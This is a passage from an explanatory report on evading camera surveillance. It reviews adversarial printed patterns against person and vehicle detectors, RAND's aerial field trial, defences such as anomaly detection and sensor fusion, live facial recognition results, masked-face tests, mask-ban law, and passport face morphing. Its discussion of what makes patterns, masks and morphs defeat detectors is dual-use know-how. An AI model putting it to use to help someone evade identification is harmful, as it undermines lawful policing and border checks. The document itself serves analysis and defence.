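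Another approach is anomaly detection, in which a separate program looks for suspicious patterns in the picture and usually blanks them out before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, most of this general kind, against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Average precision for people was 31% with no defence and 56% to 77% with the nine defences in the main comparison.

One of the best-performing methods took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In tests with printed patterns, it also tended to misidentify people as patterns, which caused the detector to make further errors.

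Anomaly detectors perform poorly on patterns unlike those in their training data, a weakness that *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also identifies in defences generally. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a broader collection, then tested them on two kinds of pattern it did not contain. Average precision ranged from 4% to 52% before retraining and from 22% to 73% afterwards. More varied training data helps, but one defence gained only four points on one of the unfamiliar patterns.

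Natural-looking patterns were the hardest for the defences to counter, although they were also the least effective against an undefended detector. That trade-off may be weakening. Huang and colleagues ran a pattern-spotting program on 525 photographs of each design. It flagged as many as 378 photographs of an earlier design but only one of theirs.

Two of the eleven defences have a mathematically proven minimum performance, which holds only if the number and size of the patterns stay within set limits. In a test within those limits, these two scored 68% to 71%, while the best defences without a proven minimum stayed above 80%.

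Checking for consistency over time is the least developed of these ideas. Huang and colleagues tested several patterns on a detector for self-driving cars that combines views from different cameras and moments. The results are hard to interpret because the failure rate was already 36% without any pattern. Two patterns left that rate unchanged, and the team's own pattern raised it to 66%. Two earlier designs raised it to 58% and 65%, although Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier designs work poorly against this sort of system.

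Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining partial defences instead of looking for a single complete one. If the system loses track of someone halfway across an open square, or detects them on the thermal camera but not the ordinary one, that inconsistency is a reason to check.

Any such check would need testing on ordinary crowds, because real evaders are so rare that nearly all its alerts could be for people wearing loud prints for other reasons.

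### The European Commission researchers' attempt to repeat an attack

Nearly all the success rates above come from teams testing their own designs. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked at what an outsider could reproduce. It used a published attack on software that reads traffic signs, so its findings apply to person detectors only by analogy.

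The two had to fix faults in the published code and work out settings that the original paper did not state. The attack then held in 75% of simulated views, close to the 78% reported in the paper. When they used a different set of simulated views, the figure fell to 55%, which suggests that the attack was fitted too closely to its own test conditions.

They then simulated the small errors that occur when somebody prints a patch, sticks it on a sign and photographs it. The success rate dropped from 70% with no errors to 7% with slight misplacement and changes of colour, lighting and perspective combined. On a real stop sign in the laboratory, slightly adjusting the camera was enough to change the outcome.

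Hamon and Junklewitz, who have expertise in both AI and security, could not find a stable way to produce working patches in the limited time they had. They concluded that such attacks on real roads would take significant resources and knowledge.

This was one attack by one small team under time pressure, so its failure does not show what a patient group could manage. Much of the effort went into programming, which AI tools have made far easier since 2023. The printing, placing and filming have not become easier in the same way, and Hamon and Junklewitz saw those steps as a severe limit on physical attacks.

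### Whether laboratory success carries over to deployed systems

The main reason to take the laboratory results seriously is that detectors have much in common. Patterns computed against one model often work to some extent on related models, and a supplier may well build a product on an openly published one. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a Dutch study of vehicle detection, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf judge that an attack needing full access to the model is unlikely against well-protected military systems. They add that open models make such attacks easier, though nobody knows by how much. A city's camera system may have much weaker protection than a military one.

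Huang and colleagues go further and argue that long runs of missed detections directly disrupt real surveillance. They support this with a simulation and with the claim that all deployed systems depend on a detector of this kind, but they offer no survey of such systems. They acknowledge in their introduction that the impact of earlier patterns on deployed surveillance has been "significantly lower than expected".

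The experiments show that detectors of this type have a real weakness, which better accuracy on ordinary footage does not remove. They give no usable estimate of how often a particular camera network would miss someone wearing a pattern. An estimate would require testing the actual product, with its own cameras and alert rules, on a varied group of people who walk past both in the patterns and in ordinary clothes. Testers would have to log every pass, as the National Physical Laboratory did in its face recognition tests. Without such a test, there is no good evidence either that a product is safe from these patterns or that they would work as well on the street as in the laboratory.

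Ease probably matters more than any of this for predicting what evaders will do. Hamon and Junklewitz observe that an attack is unlikely if an easier one gets the same result, and that someone who wants software to misread a sign might manage it by altering the sign at random. A person avoiding a camera can cover up or walk another way. The simple edits in the web-page study are consistent with this. Printed patterns would become more attractive if the simpler methods stopped working, or if ready-made patterns worked reliably outdoors. RAND, an American research organisation, set out to test whether they do against detection from the air.

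## RAND's field test of patterns against aerial detection

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether such attacks threaten the US military. In their scenario, the Department of Defense is searching for one valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, radar images and intercepted signals. Analysts can look at only a small share of the material, so AI screens all of it and people check what it flags. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset.

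RAND did not consider tampering with data inside the military's network, reasoning that an intruder who got that far could do worse. For lack of time and money, it also left out decoys, which overwhelm the people checking alerts with false ones. That omission matters because much of what RAND's patterns produced turned out to be false detections.

### What it is worth to know the model

To test how much an attacker needs to know, RAND used small images that a computer could process quickly instead of aerial ones. The team trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels across and from one of ten categories, such as dogs or trucks. The network labelled 73% of test images correctly. The team then altered images digitally under five assumptions about the attacker. An attacker without a copy of the network had to work out the changes on a substitute network.

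| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the network | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing among ten equally common categories would score 10%, so an attacker who knew nothing still reduced the network's accuracy most of the way to chance. Complete secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues still advise the military to protect its models and training data, because each missing piece of information makes the attacker do more work.

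The experiment may understate the value of secrecy. The attacker who "knew nothing" still knew the ten categories, and RAND suggests that the substitute network may have closely resembled the target network because CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to mimic a different camera raised the target network's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%.

Secrecy made more difference in a recent test on pictures of uncrewed boats. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, added patterns to the pictures on a computer. Detectors missed 18% to 23% of the boats when the attacker knew the exact model, 18% to 29% when the attacker knew only its family, and 5% to 8% when the detector was of a different design. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 pictures, so the lowest ones represent two or three boats.

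RAND also tried to defend against theft of the model by training several models, so that one could be replaced if it leaked. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10% to 12% when attacked by someone who knew nothing about them. A single model trained on all the data scored 18%, so the precaution made the system weaker.

### The trial in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the outdoor trial more fully. The team drove a Jeep, which stood in for the enemy asset, around a property in the California desert, among cabins, trees, glare and dust. A drone filmed 22 sequences from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with printed patterns on the Jeep or on the ground along its route.

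The team had adapted three copies of one openly published detector to views from above, using satellite images, photographs from aircraft and drone pictures of a Humvee. RAND assumed the attacker knew all three completely.

Before testing outdoors, the team added the patterns digitally to existing pictures. RAND reported that this cut detection rates to nearly zero for all three detectors. It measured this with average precision, which also falls when a detector makes many false detections. The companion paper also gives average recall, which is the share of real objects the detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter tests of how well it outlines them. The table shows average precision followed by average recall for the larger of two pattern sizes.

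| Detector adapted to | No pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| Photographs from aircraft | 45% / 62% | 27% / 38% | 0% / 1% |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71% / 77% | 71% / 76% | 2% / 73% |

The Humvee detector's average precision fell sharply because the pattern added false detections, but the detector still found almost as many vehicles as before. The satellite detector hardly worked even without a pattern. Only the aircraft detector clearly missed objects because of the pattern, and a random pattern of the same size caused part of that loss.

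RAND reported that printed patterns tested outdoors disturbed the detectors at low altitude, but not above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them clearly. Hartnett and colleagues, describing the same trial, found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

The two accounts probably differ in what they count as an effect. In RAND's example from 100 feet, the detector marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one, but an analyst who checked either alert would still have seen a Jeep. The 100-foot figure is therefore the height at which the visible disturbance in detection ended, and it does not mean that the Jeep was hidden below that height.

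The team checked whether it had made a mistake. The patterns caused false detections when someone photographed them close up with a phone, and they worked when added digitally to the desert footage. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was scale. The team had designed one pattern to span 48 metres of ground in satellite images, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital test, shrinking either the pattern or the picture around it to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect. RAND concluded that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a pattern as big as a football field, which no vehicle could carry.

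The test was a single attempt with modest resources. The team used between one and eight hours of computing time on each detector, tried one method of attack, and mostly skipped a step meant to keep patterns effective when printed and filmed. It judged some results by eye. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that far greater resources would not have helped much, but they call this conjecture.

### A different result from Adelaide

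Du, Chen and colleagues, based at two Australian universities, reported more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They filmed three cars from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres, both above the 100 feet (about 30 metres) at which RAND's patterns stopped working. Printed patterns reduced the detector's confidence by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the light. The 100-foot limit is therefore specific to RAND's patterns, camera and detectors.

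A detector can lose confidence in an object and still detect it. A car that scored 0.9 would score about 0.68 after a 25% cut, above the usual threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.14 after an 85% cut.

The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the detector completely and had computed the patterns from pictures of the same street and car park. The outdoor trial had no random patterns for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns alone lowered confidence by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor effect may not have come from the computed design.

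The table of outdoor figures in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats numbers credited to Du and colleagues, so the paper adds no new outdoor trial to confirm the result. It cites more recent work by other teams on physical patterns for aerial images.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND also argued that even a far better pattern would not be enough. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still correctly identify a moving vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. That is often enough for good software to reconstruct the vehicle's route. No pattern in the trial came close to 99%.

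The 3.3 seconds is also an average. If detection in each frame is independent, the vehicle has a 37% chance of going undetected for 3.3 seconds and a 5% chance of going undetected for ten.

In an endnote, RAND acknowledges assuming that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. This is rarely true of video, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. RAND's own trial also suggests that errors are correlated, since the effect of the patterns depended on the drone's height, which barely changes between frames. In Adelaide, the result depended on the car and on whether it stood in sun or shade.

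In every row of the table, the detector fails in 99% of frames overall. The rows differ in how long a success or failure lasts before the detector gets another independent chance.

| Each outcome lasts | Average wait for a detection | Unseen after 10 seconds | Unseen after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | 5% | practically never |
| One second | about 100 seconds | 90% | 55% |
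| The whole time in view | usually no detection at all | 99% | 99% |

Real footage probably falls between the top and bottom rows. Huang and colleagues typically found half-second runs of misses in simulated street video, which suggests that real footage may often be nearer the top, but they tested the detection of people and used much less effective patterns. RAND did not measure how long failures lasted in its footage. Its general point holds if the view of the vehicle keeps changing as it turns or passes through shade, but 3.3 seconds is close to the best case for the defender.

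The calculation also depends on how much of the video the software examines. A system that analyses one frame a second to save computing power would take 100 seconds on average to make a correct detection, even if every frame were independent. One correct detection in 100 frames is useful only if the software can distinguish it from false detections, which may be more frequent.

Correlation between frames can also help the defender. Ordinary scenes change gradually, so a detection that suddenly vanishes is suspicious. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024), a study of self-driving cars, compared a detector's outputs half a second apart. The difference averaged 46.9 when a pattern had come into view and 25.5 when none had. When the difference was large, the software looked for a pattern.

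### Combining sensors and image sizes

RAND recommended making the attacker fool several kinds of detection at once. A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on a radar image or an intercepted signal. Running detectors on the same picture at several sizes should also help, because the digital patterns were so sensitive to scale and the attacker cannot control the height or angle from which an aircraft films.

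The rule for combining sensors matters as much as their number. Suppose a camera, a radar and a signals receiver each miss 10% of targets and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases, all independently, and an evader defeats the camera completely. If one sensor is enough to trigger an alert, the system misses 1% of such evaders and has a false alarm rate of about 3%. If two sensors must agree, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.03%, but the system misses 19% of the evaders because both remaining sensors have to detect them.

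Sensors can also fail together, even when nobody is trying to fool them. RAND examined the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. RAND concluded that majority voting may not be enough, and that a system should keep tracking an object even when it is unsure what the object is.

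RAND based this advice on reasoning and on the Uber case, and did not test a combined system. Reifschneider's boat study comes closer to testing one. In its design for defending a port, a radar track with no matching camera detection raises an alarm, so hiding from the camera attracts attention. In 420 attempts, no pattern made a detector label a hostile boat as a harmless type.

An ordinary physical disguise can defeat this arrangement, because the radar detects a boat and the camera identifies it as harmless, so the two don't conflict. Reifschneider therefore added checks on whether a boat moves like the type it resembles. These flagged 4.9% of ordinary approaches, and 12.3% of those by recreational craft. Reifschneider did all of this on a computer, using ship-transponder records in place of radar data.

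### Streets, borders and newer detectors

RAND's reassuring conclusion depends heavily on distance. Its realistic military case involves an aircraft at 25,000 feet, up to 250 kilometres from the target. Street cameras often film people from less than 30 metres, within the range at which RAND's printed patterns had some effect, so the problem of scale that made them fail is much smaller there. A camera watching miles of open border is more like the aircraft.

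Time in view also differs, since an aircraft may follow a vehicle for many minutes but a pedestrian may cross a camera's view in five seconds. Even if frames are independent, as RAND assumed, a pedestrian the detector misses in 99% of frames would pass undetected 22% of the time. Many street cameras also have no radar to check them against, so a city cannot assume it has the protection RAND relied on.

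RAND's argument that most such attacks are impractical carries over better to non-state actors. RAND assumed the attacker was a state, and a smuggling group or a lone protester would find the same work harder, although openly published detectors and AI coding tools have reduced the difference since 2022.

Newer models have improved both detection and attacks. RAND's detectors used a design from 2015, and the Adelaide team's used one from 2018. The more recent detectors in the boat study found 91% to 96% of undisguised boats, and the patterns hid only a minority of the boats. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage made with image-editing models also worked against detectors that its designers had not targeted.

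Researchers have also begun to design attacks against whole systems instead of single detectors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks on self-driving software and found limitations that kept them from affecting the driving much. An attack designed against the whole system raised the rate of driving violations by around 70%. RAND's finding that fooling a detector need not defeat the system is sound, but it describes attacks that were not designed to defeat a whole system.

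RAND expected to have to revise its judgement. It drew a lesson from the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and answered a new trick faster gained the advantage. It estimated that technicians could update software within hours and retrain staff within weeks. It didn't estimate how long it would take to notice an attack, which it said depended on luck and on how often people made spot checks. Once defenders have found a pattern, they can train the model to recognise it.

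### Ordinary concealment

RAND's broadest conclusion is that an enemy often has cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide than computed patterns. Its radar and speech-recognition experiments largely supported this, although RAND warned that computed attacks on speech systems were maturing.

For cameras, the conclusion rests on argument, because Hartnett and colleagues never tested ordinary camouflage. They say a computed pattern should be taken seriously only if it works at least about as well as simple methods, but they leave that comparison to future work. They did not think the omission mattered much, since their patterns failed almost completely.

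Simple methods have limits too. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 234 photographs of military vehicles under foliage or netting. Seen close up from the ground, the vehicles were generally still clearly visible, but it was difficult to tell one type from another. Ordinary covering therefore interferes with recognition more than detection, at least at short range. The nearest equivalent on a city street is a mask or a scarf.

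## Covered faces and live facial recognition in city streets

The Metropolitan Police in London first used live facial recognition in 2016 and began using it routinely in January 2020. The software searches a passing crowd for people on a list, and the simplest way to try to avoid a match is to cover one's face. Police results count only the faces that the software found, so they are of little use for measuring how often covering one's face works.

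### From a passing face to a police stop

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) rejected a challenge to the force's policy and described how the process works. Cameras on a van or a lamppost watch a "zone of recognition", the area in which they can capture usable pictures of faces. The software compares the template of each face with those on the watchlist. If no score passes the threshold, it deletes the template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

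Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial at London railway stations, an operator logs each alert and confers with an engagement officer, who makes the final decision. They must consider whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings could have caused a mistake.

Under both forces' policies, officers are normally expected to speak to the person if the match looks sound. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention.

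A false match can still lead to a bad encounter with police. In February 2024, the Met's system flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge. The man on the watchlist was his brother, whom a court wanted for breach of bail. Officers doubted they had the right person, but they questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement.

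An officer in the street can at least question the person and look at their documents, but an investigator who runs a stored picture through a database can't do either and may make no other checks. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* (Ojo), an article for a network of civil liberties groups, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, after a bank investigator's search produced her name. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites Washington Post reporting that showed US officers routinely arrest the most likely match without investigating first, although their rules treat a match only as a lead.

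### Results from London and Western Australia

*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the Met's figures for the year to September 2025. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) covers a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, where officers used cameras fixed to lampposts and similar street furniture instead of a van. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final results of a trial that ended on 31 October 2026, after 100 deployments at 43 places.

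| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | about 11,300 |

The London programme is still growing. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police's statement on the court case, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for lamppost cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

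London had about one false alert per 300,000 faces and Western Australia one per 153,000, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests. Precision was also high. In Western Australia, 97% of the system's 292 alerts were correct. In London, Holgate and Farbey record 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of December 2024, none of them false.

People on the watchlist were also far more common than in the worked example at the start, which had ten per million passers-by. London's arrests alone came to about 320 per million faces. Officers choose crime hotspots for the cameras and fill the watchlist with people they think may be nearby.

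A correct alert means the software matched the right person, but that person may not be wanted for arrest. In Western Australia, 146 of the people identified were registered sex offenders, and officers then spoke to them. One alert can fall into more than one category. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported 33 alerts in the first week, but the arrests, offenders, welfare checks and errors it listed add up to 44. In London, Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not the serious wanted criminals the police say they are looking for.

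The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Without a similar area for comparison, it is impossible to separate the effect of the cameras from other causes, including the extra officers who came with them.

Whether the software misidentifies Black people more often than others is disputed. Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the software made mistakes equally often with everyone, eight or more out of ten would be plausible, by the usual 95% test, only if Black people made up at least about 44% of the faces scanned. They make up 13.5% of London's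 population. Their share at the chosen hotspots may be much higher, but it can't be worked out from the system's records because unmatched faces are deleted at once.

The force also cites laboratory tests from 2023 that found no significant differences by race or gender at a threshold of 0.6. It has used 0.64 since July 2024.

### Wanted people who passed unrecognised

The police counts do not include a miss rate. According to British Transport Police policy, the force can measure the hit rate only by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a test list and counting how often the system flags them. The 962 arrests in London do not show whether the system recognised nearly all the listed people who passed or only a third of them.

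Operational counts show the drop in false alerts when the threshold is raised, but not the extra misses that come with it. In roughly the first eight months of 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6, London had one false alert per 33,435 faces. After the threshold rose to 0.64, the rate fell to about a ninth of that.

The trial at London's railway stations shows how little can be learned from a system that produces few alerts. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reported that the trial ended in September with more than half a million faces scanned and no arrests. At the Met's rate of arrests per face scanned, scanning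 that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests.

Perhaps hardly anyone on the list passed the cameras. The force limited its list largely to people with a record of offending on the railway, who may have been elsewhere. If two of them had shown their faces to a system with an 89% hit rate, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the chance of missing both would have been only about 1%. This doesn't rule out that many listed people passed with their faces covered or turned away. Ojo reports that a British immigration trial on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead also found no match when it compared thousands of passengers with a list of 6,535 suspected offenders.

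The people police catch with live facial recognition are probably not typical of those trying to hide. London's deployments are overt, with signs, marked vehicles and usually advance notice online. In Croydon, officers arrested a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival they found a man wanted since 2015. Both walked past the cameras with their faces visible enough to match. The system is evidently useful for finding people whom ordinary police work had missed for years, but a fugitive who read the signs and covered up would not appear in the arrest figures.

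A city that wants to know how covered faces affect its system would have to ask the volunteers on its test list to wear ordinary masks and scarves on some of their passes by the cameras, and publish the hit rates for covered and uncovered faces.

### NIST's tests of masked faces

The Covid-19 pandemic prompted large tests of this kind, though not in the street. In July 2020, the US standards institute NIST reported on 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. It used about six million photographs of a million people and digitally added a mask to one photograph in each pair. The algorithms had to confirm that both photographs showed the same person.

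Without masks, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of photo pairs showing the same person. With masks, they rejected about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms rejected between 20% and 50%. False matches did not increase, so masks mainly made the software fail to recognise people.

NIST's next report, published late in 2020, covered algorithms submitted after the pandemic began. Some developers had already cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms now failed on between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces, which NIST compared with the state of the art for uncovered faces in 2017. However, when both pictures showed a masked face, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as when the stored picture showed an uncovered one. Police who put a picture of a masked suspect on a watchlist could therefore expect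 more false alerts.

The same year, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and algorithms on 582 volunteers, with and without real masks. The typical combination identified 93% of volunteers without masks and 77% of those with masks. The best identified 96% of those with masks.

Results from 2020 are too old to estimate what a current system misses, but they do show that a mask is a much weaker disguise than it was before developers trained their software on masked faces. They also overstate how well the software would work on the street, because the people in these tests stood still and faced the camera. Someone in a crowd may be moving, poorly lit and partly hidden, so a mask removes information from an image that is already worse.

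### Hong Kong, CV Dazzle and clothing for sale

Many people cover their faces without knowing how well it works. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks and goggles and held up umbrellas, and in August some of them pulled down new "smart" lampposts that they feared would recognise faces. The government said the lampposts did not recognise faces and collected data on traffic and air quality. Protesters also covered up to protect themselves from tear gas and to avoid being recognised in photographs by employers or relatives. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests, but many were arrested on the spot, so the total does not show whether covering faces defeated any software.

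In 2010 the American artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designs meant to stop software from detecting a face, named after the "dazzle" patterns painted on ships in the First World War. Harvey designed them to defeat one widely used face detector, published in 2001, and later explained that the original looks were not meant for the neural networks that replaced it. The designs remain popular as a form of protest. In London, a group of artists called the Dazzle Club held silent walks with painted faces after it emerged in 2019 that the owners of the King's Cross estate had used facial recognition there.

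Clothing brands now sell a similar idea. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) describes designers who use prints, infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories. One of these designers, Nicole Scheller, founded the Leipzig label Urban Privacy in 2017, and its products include a pouch that cuts a phone off from its network. The co-founder of Vollebak, a brand that does not make such clothing, believes the clothing is close to becoming mainstream. Experts cited by Yaacov say its effectiveness varies with the surveillance system and the conditions.

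Independent tests of the garments on sale are scarce. The closest evidence comes from clothing that researchers printed themselves, which often failed to hide the wearer from newer person detectors. Hiding the wearer from a person detector would not show that a printed coat prevents facial recognition, because watchlist cameras look for faces and the coat leaves the face uncovered. Buyers have no good reason to believe a claim that a garment "confuses facial recognition" unless the seller names the systems, distances and number of people in the test.

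Yaacov cites a poll in which about 60% of British respondents saw facial recognition as "another step toward turning Britain into a surveillance society". The Metropolitan Police says that about 80% of Londoners support its use of the technology. Both figures may be accurate, since someone can want the police to find rapists and still worry that the cameras will lead to wider surveillance.

### When a covering attracts an officer

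A covered face may defeat facial recognition software but still attract the attention of police nearby. During a Met trial in Romford, east London, in early 2019, a man covered his face with his hat and jacket as he walked past the camera, the trade journalist Thompson (2019) reports in *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial*. Officers stopped him and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

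The Met said officers stopped the man because they believed he was acting suspiciously, and that he became aggressive and made threats. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who saw the stop, said in The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* that there was nothing suspicious about him. She said the police had demanded his identification and been aggressive before he swore at them. The force said it had told officers to "use their judgment" about people who avoided the cameras. Before a trial the previous month, it had said it would not treat declining a scan as suspicious in itself.

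The software played no part in this stop. Officers had seen the man cover his face, and stopping him made him identify himself, which the camera could not do. Covering up is conspicuous in a quiet street where few others are masked, so a person who does it may avoid a small chance of an alert but run a larger chance of being questioned by an officer. On a cold day, or in a city where many people wear masks for their health, a covered face gives an officer much less reason to single someone out.

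Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, studied six of the Met's early trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, a much worse record than the force reports now. They also argued that treating avoidance as suspicious undermines any claim that the public consents to being scanned. Western Australia does not claim consent, and its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) accepts that people who walk through the zone cannot opt out. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, called Western Australia's trial "an outrageous act of police overreach".

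Suspicion of disguise can also make a false match harder to escape, because differences between the two faces can then seem to support the match. Ojo describes how police at a St Petersburg station detained the Russian rock singer Dmitry Galyanskikh in April 2026, after a system matched him to a Ukrainian journalist whom a Russian court had sentenced in his absence. One officer examined Galyanskikh's stubble and hair for signs of a disguise. Police eventually released him.

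### The dispute over mask bans

Governments restrict face coverings mainly by banning them in certain places or at certain events, or by letting police order people to remove them. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police order removal, but only in an area and for a period that a senior officer has authorised. The officer giving the order must reasonably believe that the person is wearing the item wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. A person who refuses can be jailed for up to a month or fined up to £1,000.

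The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the British government in 2025, went further by making it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in an area that police had designated. It included defences for health, religious observance and work. Ministers argued that some protesters used masks to commit crimes and avoid conviction. Civil liberties groups replied that the offence would also apply to peaceful people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as exiles demonstrating outside the embassy of a government that might punish their families.

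Hong Kong's government used an emergency regulation to ban masks at public gatherings from 5 October 2019, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. It argued that anonymity encouraged violence and obstructed investigation. The following weeks included some of the worst clashes of the protest movement, among them the sieges of two universities. The ban did not bring the quick calm the government wanted, though nobody can say how violent those weeks would have been without it.

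The lower court struck the regulation down in November. In April 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted the ban for unlawful gatherings but not for lawful ones, and ruled against letting officers remove masks by force. That December, the Court of Final Appeal upheld the ban for both, reasoning that a peaceful march can turn violent. By then, Hong Kong's pandemic rules required everyone to wear a mask in public.

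France has banned face coverings in nearly all public places since 2011, which mostly affects Muslim women who wear the full veil. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban because it accepted the aim of "living together", but rejected the government's public safety argument. The court considered it enough for public safety to require people to show their faces when there was a particular risk or a suspicion of identity fraud. This reasoning supports a limited power to make people uncover their faces, rather than a general ban, when identification is the only purpose.

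Health has been the more contentious issue in the United States. Nassau County, next to New York City, banned face coverings in public in August 2024, with exemptions for health and religion. Violators face up to a year in jail. Disabled residents sued, fearing harassment because passers-by and police officers cannot see why someone needs a mask. A federal judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the law had harmed them.

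Live facial recognition strengthens the arguments both for and against banning masks at protests. Police have more reason to want a ban, because a mask now hides the wearer from a search of thousands of photographs as well as from witnesses. But protesters also have more reason to wear masks, since an uncovered face gives away more than it did when someone had to recognise it. The Met's own policy warns authorising officers that cameras near a demonstration may deter people from taking part, and the UN Human Rights Committee defends covering one's face in response to surveillance technology. A ban would expose more faces to the cameras only if officers enforced it, and in a crowd of thousands they would have to judge person by person whether each mask was worn because of illness, faith, fear or criminal intent.

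## Morphed passport photographs at European borders

An impostor at a passport gate needs to match the passport photograph, unlike someone who covers their face in the street to avoid recognition. A face morph, which blends two people's faces into one picture, can match both of them and let them travel on the same passport.

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the problem with a story about a wanted criminal who finds a cheap flight, realises that his passport would get him arrested and calls a friend for help. *Face Morphing*, a page from their University of Bologna laboratory, credits the group with first showing that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to morphed photographs, even under controlled conditions in which it is otherwise reliable.

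### Why one photograph can match two people

A border gate can't require a near-perfect match between the live face and the passport photograph, because the photograph may be almost ten years old, and an honest traveller may have aged or gained weight, or may be standing in poor light.

Many systems measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two templates. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures of unrelated people score around 0 because their templates are roughly at right angles. A template exactly halfway between those of two unrelated people would be 45 degrees from each and score about 0.71 against both. Actual scores are lower because a real morph's template is seldom exactly halfway and the live picture differs from the one used to make the morph. They can still be high enough to pass, because the threshold allows for years of ageing.

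The low false match rates quoted for automated border gates do not mean the gates will reject morphed photographs, because those rates are measured on pairs of unrelated people, whereas a morph contains some of the traveller's own features.

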